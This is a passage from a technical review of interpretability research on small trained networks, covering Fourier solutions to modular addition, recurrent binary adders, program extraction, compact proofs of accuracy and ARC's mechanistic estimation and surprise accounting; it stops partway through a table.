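The networks in the sentiment study had different designs, but almost all used a line attractor, which could suggest that the task determines the mechanism. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this idea on three tasks: adding up the relevant one of two inputs, remembering three bits, and remembering an angle. For each task, they trained 40 ordinary networks with different random starting weights. All learned the usual mechanism, with lines, cubes or rings of fixed points.

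They then trained more networks, penalizing activity that could be used in a linear formula to predict an earlier network's activity. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that produces the output, since all networks that solve the task must share it.

The new networks also learned the tasks, though their outputs for the three-bit memory were slightly less clean. They stored information in oscillations instead of stable states. In one of the three-bit networks, the search found no stable fixed points at the eight memories. For the angle task, the direction in which the activity encoded the angle rotated over time instead of staying the same, as it did in the ordinary networks.

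The two mechanisms also behave differently under unusual conditions. The ordinary networks usually did better under training conditions, but one oscillating network was moderately better at adding up very noisy inputs, and another was much better at remembering an angle when both the noise and the delay were large. Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers in ordinary tests and still fail on different inputs.

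In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) describe the result of ordinary training as one point in a vast space of possible solutions. The agreement among ordinarily trained networks shows which solutions the training method favours, but a network trained another way needs its own analysis, even for the same task.

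## Small trained networks rewritten as formulas or programs

Ordinary training sometimes produces a network whose computation can be written as a short formula, even without restrictions on its connections. The best-studied example is addition modulo p. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and is trained to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, the answer for 3 and 5 is 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

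### Adding with waves

The network gives a score to every possible answer c and chooses the highest. In many trained networks, the score is close to a sum of cosines,

score of c = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where k runs over a few whole numbers called frequencies. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p and every cosine equals 1. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
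|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the margin can be tiny. For p = 113 and k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. Adding the cosines for k = 35, 41, 42 and 52 brings the right answer's total to 5 and the wrong answer's to 1.4.

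To calculate these scores, the network first turns each number into a point on a circle. With w = 2πk/p, the number a becomes (cos wa, sin wa). It then combines the two points using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. A weighted sum of the two results gives cos(w(a + b − c)) for each c.

The method depends on the symmetry of the task. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged, and counting up from any number returns to it after p steps. These symmetries make waves natural coordinates for the task, as they are for the ring of oscillators.

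Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the five frequencies above in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. Its attention part combines information from a and b, a layer of 512 ReLUs processes the result, and a readout produces 113 scores. The attention part can multiply because it weights one set of input-dependent numbers by another.

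Nanda and colleagues noticed repeating patterns in the network's activity and applied a Fourier transform to its weights. They found that the network had learned to use cosines without being programmed to. Only six frequencies were substantial in the input weights, and the later parts of the network used five of them. A formula with one adjustable coefficient per frequency accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c.

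To test whether the network depends on these waves, they also removed each of the five frequencies from the scores in turn, and each removal made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the error by 70 per cent. In the ReLU layer, 433 of the 512 units closely followed a quadratic expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those units with their fitted expressions raised the error by 3 per cent and did not change any answers.

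When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error fell to a fifth of its already tiny value. So the unexplained 5 per cent of the variance is probably mostly noise left over from training. But this also means the formula describes a slightly cleaned-up version of the network rather than the network itself.

The formula also helped explain grokking, in which these networks first memorize their examples and only much later, rather suddenly, get new pairs right. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the five frequencies alone could do the task and found that the general method had been growing for about 8,000 passes through the data before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. Nanda and colleagues note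 that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

### Weights without training

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their input. Each unit has a frequency k and three phases. It adds the cosines of two angles,

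A = 2πka/p + φ1 and B = 2πkb/p + φ2,

and squares the sum:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

Only the last term contains a + b. The output weight for answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ3). Gromov chooses φ1 and φ2 at random and sets φ3 = φ1 + φ2. The phases then drop out of the a + b term, so the contributions of all units add up at the right answer. The other terms keep their random phases and mostly cancel. With N units, the a + b part of the output grows in proportion to N, while the rest grows roughly with the square root of N, so the solution is approximate but becomes more accurate as N grows.

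Trained networks had weights of the same form. Their phases nearly satisfied Gromov's condition and cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases do. The formula also covers tasks such as a² + b² if a and b are replaced by their squares. Gromov could not find weights for multiplication, which networks can also learn. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the approach to two more modular tasks and again found that trained networks learn similar weights.

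He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* how the units of a trained network work together. They trained networks of 512 ReLUs to add numbers modulo p = 23. Every unit settled on a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 available frequencies. Units that shared a frequency had phases spread almost evenly around the circle, which cancels unwanted terms more reliably than random phases would.

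For units that square their input, He and colleagues proved that such a network approximates a "flawed indicator function". This function peaks at the right answer and has smaller peaks elsewhere, so the network still chooses correctly. The smaller peaks arise because the network uses the same input weights for both numbers, which makes φ1 and φ2 equal and the output phase twice the input phase. The phases then also drop out of the terms cos 2A and cos 2B, which raise the scores of 2a and 2b by half as much as that of a + b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer is 1, but the scores of 6 and 3 also rise, each by half as much.

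He and his colleagues also derived which frequency each unit ends up with. During training, the frequencies compete within a unit, and the one with the best combination of initial size and phase alignment comes to dominate. This result about learning dynamics explains why two networks that use the same method can have different frequencies.

The exact theory is less complete for ReLUs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU units with suitable cosine weights give the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider, but it doesn't prove that training will find those weights. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU unit trained on the task need not settle on one frequency. The counterexample relies on the range where a ReLU outputs zero, so it remains open whether a unit must settle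 on one frequency when its activation function is smooth and positive everywhere.

Similar waves appear in other settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a unit in a model trained on arithmetic with variables matches Gromov's formula almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products from the trigonometric identity in an image generator that draws the answer. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the single-frequency pattern to groups, which are sets of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. All these tasks share the symmetry that makes waves useful.

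### Clock and Pizza

Networks that perform the same addition perfectly can use different formulas. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had normal attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could not multiply inputs together.

The network with normal attention used the method described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network also placed the numbers on circles, but it then averaged the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of this line depends only on a + b. Finding the right line is like finding the right slice of a pizza. This step requires no multiplication, only absolute values, each of which two ReLUs can produce, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

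The Pizza score has an additional factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and it is hard to tell which line it is on. Four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7 show the difference:

| Pair | Clock score of answer 1, k = 1 | Pizza score of answer 1, k = 1 |
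|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula only 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another, so additional circles can help with pairs that one circle handles poorly.

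Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at different points between constant and normal. As attention became more normal, the formula the networks learned switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and the switch came later in wider networks. Many networks followed neither formula. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task placed the numbers on circles at all, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Qian and Pehlevan needed a special penalty to get alternative mechanisms, but Zhong and colleagues got them with small changes in design or in the starting weights.

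Later researchers can use the measures from this study to check which formula fits a network. One of them, distance irrelevance, is low if the right answer's score depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with normal attention. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied it to networks trained with several learning rules and got values between 0.976 and 0.990, which clearly fit the Clock. However, the measure is based only on scores, so it does not show how a network carries out the multiplication.

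### A network that adds numbers of any length

A researcher can run a modular addition network on every pair of inputs, because the table of answers is finite. This isn't possible for a recurrent network that adds binary numbers, because the numbers can be any length. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained networks with only two tanh units on this task. At each step, the network reads one bit of each number, starting from the right, and outputs one bit of the sum. It has to remember whether to carry a 1 to the next step.

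Training normally penalizes a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. This penalty never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights even when every answer is right. Anselmi argues that this makes the network fragile on long inputs, and uses a penalty that is zero when the probability of the right answer is between 0.90 and 0.98. Below 0.90 the usual penalty applies, and above 0.98 a different penalty discourages overconfidence.

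The error dropped to zero after 8,717 passes when the training data contained all 256 sums of two four-bit numbers. The 16 sums of two numbers from 0 to 3 were also enough, but training on them took 302,834 passes and an additional search that adjusted single weights. Anselmi tested the trained networks on all sums of numbers with up to 14 bits and on selected sums with up to a million bits, and found no errors.

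Tests cannot cover every length, so Anselmi also gave a proof for a simplified network. Starting from trained weights, Anselmi rounded them by hand and changed one of them slightly to make the recurrent matrix rank one. As in the low-rank networks described earlier, a single variable then carries all the memory:

Z = −0.4 h1 − 0.25 h2,

where h1 and h2 are the values of the two units. If S is the number of ones among the two input bits, the update is

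h1 = tanh(0.25S + Z − 0.7) and h2 = tanh(−2.25S − 8.75Z + 3.5),

and the output is 1 if 4h1 + h2 + 1 is positive.

A value of Z between −0.058 and 0.015 means "no carry", and a value between 0.21 and 0.283 means "carry 1". Anselmi calculated where Z can go from each region:

| Carry before | S | New Z lies between | Output | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 and 0.0061 | 0 | 0 |
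| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 and −0.0380 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 and 0.2760 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 and −0.0351 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 and 0.2766 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 and 0.2443 | 1 | 1 |

Every row follows the rules of binary addition, and every new Z falls inside the region for the correct carry. The same table therefore applies at every later step. To add 3 and 1, for example, the network starts at Z = 0 and receives S = 2, 1 and 0. Z becomes 0.269, then 0.272, then −0.040, and the outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The outputs read from right to left are 100, which is 4 in binary.

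Unlike a sum of modes, this solution gives only the region that contains Z after t steps, not a formula for its exact value, but the output depends only on that region. Six checks are enough to determine this network's long-run behaviour, although no general method can do so for every recurrent network.

The new values of Z also stay at least 0.005 from the edges of their regions, and the output stays at least 0.046 from zero, so the checks still hold if all the weights change by a small enough amount. The exact solutions therefore include an open set, meaning that each solution in it is surrounded by others. This matters in practice because a computer can only store rounded weights, and rounding errors during a run do not build up.

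Anselmi's further conclusion that a suitably trained network will inevitably find such a solution does not follow, because an open set can be very small and training may never reach it. Anselmi reports that arbitrary changes by hand usually broke the network. The proof also covers only the simplified weights, while the evidence for the original trained networks comes from very thorough tests.

With three units, a designer can write a solution that is much easier to read than the trained two-unit network, which does the same job with weights that nobody would be likely to guess. In one of Anselmi's examples, the three units turn on when the total of the two input bits and the carry is at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3, respectively. The second unit gives the new carry. Adding the first and third units and subtracting the second gives the output, which is 1 when the total is odd.

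Anselmi also conjectures that recurrent networks can carry out every exact discrete task in this robust way, and that training can find the solutions. The proven examples are much simpler. Besides the adder, Anselmi trained a controller for multiplying binary numbers, but it only has to copy its input bit to one output and keep another output always on. The adder does the arithmetic, and a separate store holds the running total.

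There is also reason to doubt the conjecture in its general form. Tanh units take values between −1 and 1, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many regions with a fixed gap between them. A network that relies on such regions therefore has finitely many memory states. This is enough for addition but not for tasks that need unlimited memory, such as multiplying numbers of any length without an external store.

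### From a network to a Python program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automatically converts a trained recurrent network into a Python program. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task without errors on a large set of test examples. It then simplifies that network, identifies the separate states the network uses as memory, and searches for short formulas that describe how one state leads to the next.

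If the update is linear apart from a constant, MIPS can change the coordinates of the hidden state without changing any output, as with the ring arrangement of S4D. It searches for coordinates in which the units interact as little as possible, then rounds weights within 0.01 of a whole number.

In the network trained on binary addition, one of the tasks, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits, one for the output and one for the carry. These networks learned to add with a more conventional penalty, so Anselmi's penalty is not necessary for learning the task, although it may help a very small network stay accurate on long inputs.

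In other tasks, the states formed a regular grid. For example, if a unit takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the differences between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5 times a whole number (1, 2, 4 or 5) plus 0.2. MIPS recovers such whole numbers from grids in several dimensions. For a task that involved the last two numbers in a list, it found a two-dimensional grid that stored a pair of whole numbers.

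MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. We can infer little from this comparison about today's language models, which are far better at programming. The comparison also leaves out the main attraction of MIPS, which is that its program comes from the network's own states. A language model that writes a correct program from examples has not explained how the network does the task.

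The method requires a task with few discrete states. Michaud and colleagues used only tasks on lists of whole numbers or bits, and left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly. For bits, MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. Two bits give 4 clusters and 24 possibilities, three bits give 8 clusters and 40,320, and four bits give 16 clusters and about 21 trillion. The method can't find clusters in a network whose memory varies continuously, such as one that holds a position on a line attractor, because it has none.

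### Formulas for a classifier's decision

Many classifiers have no small set of states, but they may still base their decisions on a short formula. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, developed a way to look for it. Suppose that a network separates points inside an ellipse from points outside it, using the quantity

g = x1² + 2x2².

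The network's output could be g³, e^g or some complicated curve that rises with g, rather than g itself, so fitting a formula directly to the output may fail even if g is simple.

Wetzel solves this by comparing gradients. A function's gradient lists how fast the function changes with each input. For g it is (2x1, 4x2), and for e^g it is the same list multiplied by e^g, so the two gradients have different lengths but point in the same direction. Wetzel proves that, under certain conditions, two functions contain the same information exactly when their gradients point in the same direction everywhere. A program can therefore calculate the directions of the network's gradients and search for a short formula whose gradients have the same directions. The search combines and modifies formulas built from arithmetic, sines and exponentials.

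Wetzel tested this on networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, trained on data that followed a known formula with two to six variables. The search found the correct form or a good approximation in five of the first six experiments. For example, it recovered the ellipse and x1² + sin(x2 + x3). A program that fitted formulas directly to the classes, without a network, recovered three of the six.

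In the unsuccessful case, the data followed the rule that x1x2 divided by (x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)² had to be greater than 1. The search found a difference instead of a quotient, which Wetzel attributes to an approximation of the division. But the two formulas give exactly the same boundary, because a quotient of positive numbers is greater than 1 whenever the numerator is larger than the denominator. Training on only the two classes does not particularly favor the quotient, so the search may have described the network correctly.

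The seventh experiment shows why a formula that reproduces a network's answers may still misdescribe the network. In one class, x1x2 and x3x4 were both greater than 1, and in the other, both were less than 1, so either product alone separates the classes. The program that fitted the classes directly used only x1x2, whereas the gradients showed that the network used x1x2 + x3x4. These two expressions would classify a point differently if one product were large and the other small, but the data contained no such point.

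Wetzel classifies the method as functional, not mechanistic. It finds the quantity on which the decision depends but does not show how the 2,000 hidden units calculate it. It also does not recover the threshold, which requires a separate fit, and it cannot find a function of a single variable, because in one dimension a gradient can only point up or down. The proof requires smooth functions and data without gaps, and Wetzel recommends avoiding ReLUs because their sharp corners disturb the gradients.

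Above all, a short formula in the inputs has to exist. Wetzel's data had one by design, but a short formula that separates cats from dogs using individual pixels is hard to imagine. A later paper, *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024), applies the same search to the variables inside a network instead of its final decision.

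## Tests of whether a solution accounts for the whole network

A formula can match a network closely and still miss something important. Suppose a network outputs 1 for half of its inputs and −1 for the other half, and a formula gives the same output as the network for 999 of every 1,000 inputs and the opposite output for the remaining one. The formula accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variance in the network's output. But if all the network's mistakes are on the inputs where the two differ, the formula reproduces none of those mistakes.

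Perfect agreement with the network's outputs would not be enough, because a stored table of all the outputs would match them without explaining anything. A useful test has to measure both how much an explanation gets right and how much work it saves.

### Proving that a network is accurate

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a test. Researchers use their understanding of a network to prove that it answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. If they understand it well, the proof should be short and the proved share close to the true one. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but is the longest possible proof. Claiming only that the accuracy is at least zero needs no proof, but gives no information about the network's performance.

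Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starts, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions, and no ReLU layer. The task has only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all. On average the networks got 99.92 per cent right.

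The networks had all learned roughly the same method. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 9, 12, 3, then 12 receives about 98 per cent of the total weight. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so 12 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy was 99.93 per cent. Copying was unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000.

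To see how much they could prove with this apparently complete explanation, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof procedures. Each uses a network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The table shows four of the procedures, with results averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
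|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with parts bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' term for how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully. Someone with no understanding of the network would have to measure 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers to measure.

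The cubic proof is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It uses the fact that attention takes an average. Before the network divides by the total weight, the right answer's lead over any wrong answer is, apart from small effects of position, a sum with one term for each number in the input. The lead for the input 9, 3, 5, 7 is therefore exactly halfway between the leads for 9, 3, 3, 7 and 9, 5, 5, 7. If the network gets both of these right, it must also get 9, 3, 5, 7 right. This means the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it allows for position by assuming the worst possible order. This approach reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

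The sub-cubic proofs do not check even these combinations. They examine parts of the network separately and assume that the parts combine in the most harmful way, so the accuracy they guarantee can be far below the network's actual accuracy. Suppose that one part adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can only guarantee 0. If we know that the second part depends mainly on the largest number, we can move its average for each largest number into the first part before taking any minimum. Using this one fact raised the proved accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent, with almost no extra computation.

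Gross and colleagues also compared networks using the same kind of proof. Many of the proofs make the simplifying assumption that attention weights depend only on the size of each number. Networks that fit this assumption more closely tended to have higher proved accuracies. A proof of fixed length therefore establishes a higher accuracy when the explanation behind it is more faithful to the network.

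### Why small errors add up

The networks are almost always right, and the explanation describes them well, but the shorter proofs guarantee at most 70 per cent accuracy. The difference comes from the parts the explanation leaves out.

The network multiplies several matrices to calculate the attention weights. One component of the product is about 600 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component changes very little. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying, which leaves a small remainder for each one. Nobody has a short description of how these remainders interact, so the proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

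Random errors mostly cancel, but a proof cannot rely on this. If 32 terms each have an error of 0.01 in a random direction, the error in their sum is typically about 0.06. If all the errors point the same way, it is 0.32. After three rounds of such sums, the worst case can be about 180 times as large as the typical case. Multiplying out the full matrices could rule out the worst case, but the simplification was meant to avoid that work.

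Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors do not build up in a network. If so, the problem will be worse in networks with many layers. Even in their own one-layer networks, they could not find a much shorter proof for the part that copies numbers to the output. They also acknowledge that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

The approach still has the advantage that it can grade explanations from any source. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of a mechanistic explanation. But a low grade is hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right about everything except some harmless noise.

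### From proofs to best guesses

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of pi. Nobody can prove that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but this is the natural guess because nobody has found a pattern that would make zeros more or less common.

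ARC wants to allow the same kind of reasoning about networks. A researcher making an estimate may treat errors as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them, and then must revise the estimate. Gabriel Wu applied this idea to the network that finds the largest of four numbers. He roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds, but the estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

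ARC now calls such a prediction a mechanistic estimate. It predicts a network's average behaviour, such as its accuracy, by deduction from the weights. Averaging a network's results on random inputs also gives an estimate, but not a mechanistic one, because it assumes that untested inputs are like the tested ones.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between random sampling and mechanistic estimation with an example. Suppose a network has ten binary inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. We then run it on 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. Random sampling would now give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because the 100 results don't change the estimate of 0 for the other 924 inputs. To raise it further, we need a reason from the network's structure to think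 the other outputs are also 1. ARC expects that a short reason exists if the network always outputs 1.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but uses this rule as a guide. It accepts the restriction because sampling fails when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one case by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. If we can see from the system's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

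### Matching random sampling

ARC judges a mechanistic estimate by comparing its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's accuracy is p, the expected squared error of sampling after N runs is p(1 − p)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3 per cent and 10,000 runs, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as accurate as random sampling that takes a similar amount of computation. Under this conjecture, every network design has an estimation method, and every choice of weights has an explanation not much longer than the list of weights. Given this explanation, for any N, the method takes no longer than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor, and its squared error is no larger than that of N random samples.

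An explanation could satisfy the principle as stated by containing the right answer. To prevent this, ARC fixes part of the input at random and asks for the average output over the rest. There are then too many possible questions for a short explanation to list all the answers.

The principle only requires mechanistic methods to match sampling, because some parts of a network's behaviour may have no explanation. Suppose the output depends on ten binary inputs in an effectively random way, and there is time to check 512 of the 1,024 cases. A mechanistic method can then do only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects larger gains in trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

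A good explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it, so in another version of the conjecture, a program builds the explanation during training, with about as much computation as the training uses.

So far, the evidence for the principle comes mainly from random networks and other random mathematical objects. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights, but lists narrow and trained networks as open problems. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher writes that the organisation does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimate must use special structure.

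### Counting what remains surprising

ARC has a second, stricter measure called surprise accounting. It measures how surprising a network's behaviour still is once we have an explanation, and adds the surprise in the explanation itself. Surprise is measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight binary inputs. If we treat each output as a fair coin toss, the circuit's behavior has a surprise of 256 bits.

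| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives "true" for three of its four possible inputs, so the output is less surprising once we notice that the last gate is an OR. The pattern of NOT gates barely improves the total by itself. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite results. One of them must be true, so the final OR is always true.

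ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. It counts a trained network as fully understood if the explanation has no more bits of surprise than training needed to select the network's weights. For the circuit, 23 bits is small enough, because its designer chose one half at random and made the other half by copying the first with everything reversed.

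The number of bits depends on which alternatives one assumes. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as 1 bit only if the gate was equally likely to be an OR or an AND, with no other options. For a trained network, the alternatives and the amount of selection are harder to determine, so the comparison involves some judgement.

### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, as a challenge to researchers who hope to fully understand networks. ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent ReLU networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

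The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x and then y. Its task is to identify the second-largest number, which is the smaller of the two, and it gets this wrong about once in 13,000 lists.

We can rescale the hidden units so that their input weights are 1 and −1, without changing any output. After the network reads x, the units hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). After it reads y, they hold

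u = ReLU(y − ax) and v = ReLU(cx − y) if x is positive,

u = ReLU(y − bx) and v = ReLU(dx − y) if x is negative.

The weights a and d lie between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. The readout compares a multiple of u with a multiple of v. If the multiple of u is larger, the network outputs the first position. Otherwise, it outputs the second.

The table below uses invented weights that fit this pattern, with a = d = 0.5, b = c = 1.5 and equal multiples of u and v. The network should output the second position when y is smaller than x, so v − u should be positive exactly in that case.

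| x | y | Active units | v − u | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.5x | v | 1.5x − y | y |
| Positive | Between 0.5x and 1.5x | Both | 2x − 2y | Either |
| Positive | Above 1.5x | u | 0.5x − y | x |
| Negative | Above 0.5x | u | 1.5x − y | x |
| Negative | Between 1.5x and 0.5x | Both | 2x − 2y | Either |
| Negative | Below 1.5x | v | 0.5x − y | y |

In the four regions with one active unit, the network is always right, and the exact weights don't matter. For example, u can be active alone only if y is larger than x. In the other two regions, both units are active, and the answer depends on the balance between them. The network is right everywhere in these regions only if the coefficients of x and y in the difference are exactly the same size. With the invented weights, both coefficients are 2.

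In the trained network, the coefficients in these two regions differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line slightly tilted from the line where x equals y. The angle between the lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region, or 1/2,048 in total. Pairs of random numbers from a bell curve are equally likely to lie in every direction from zero, so the share of wrong answers is 1/2,048 divided by 2π, the number of radians in a full circle. This is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate.

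The calculation needs only a few operations, while random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. It also shows how to improve the network: setting a, b, c and d to 1 eliminates the two regions where both units are active, and the network is then always right.

For the surprise accounting, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1. It adds 4 bits for comparing the coefficients in the four simple regions, although it could leave these out because they follow from the earlier checks. It adds 11 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in each of the other two regions, because 2,048 is 2^11. The total is 40 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training had to do about this much selection, since a random network would be unlikely to have such well-balanced coefficients.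 It therefore regards the network as fully understood.

### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC's next network has four hidden units and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5 per cent accurate. The same approach still works, but checking every linear region separately would already take too many steps to count as a good explanation. ARC therefore used approximate symmetries to cover several similar regions with one calculation. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as random sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less certain than it is about the ten-parameter network. The analysis also allowed the researchers to build a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

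The third network reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Each hidden unit can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 patterns, so nobody can check the network's regions one at a time. ARC instead looked for units with a recognizable function.

Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

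new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4),

new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4),

where x is the number the network has just read. Together, these units keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, if it does.

Two more units use this information. Unit 7 subtracts the latest number from the sum of units 2 and 4, and unit 6 subtracts it from unit 2 alone. Both then apply a ReLU. For the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4, these formulas give:

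| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Units 2 + 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
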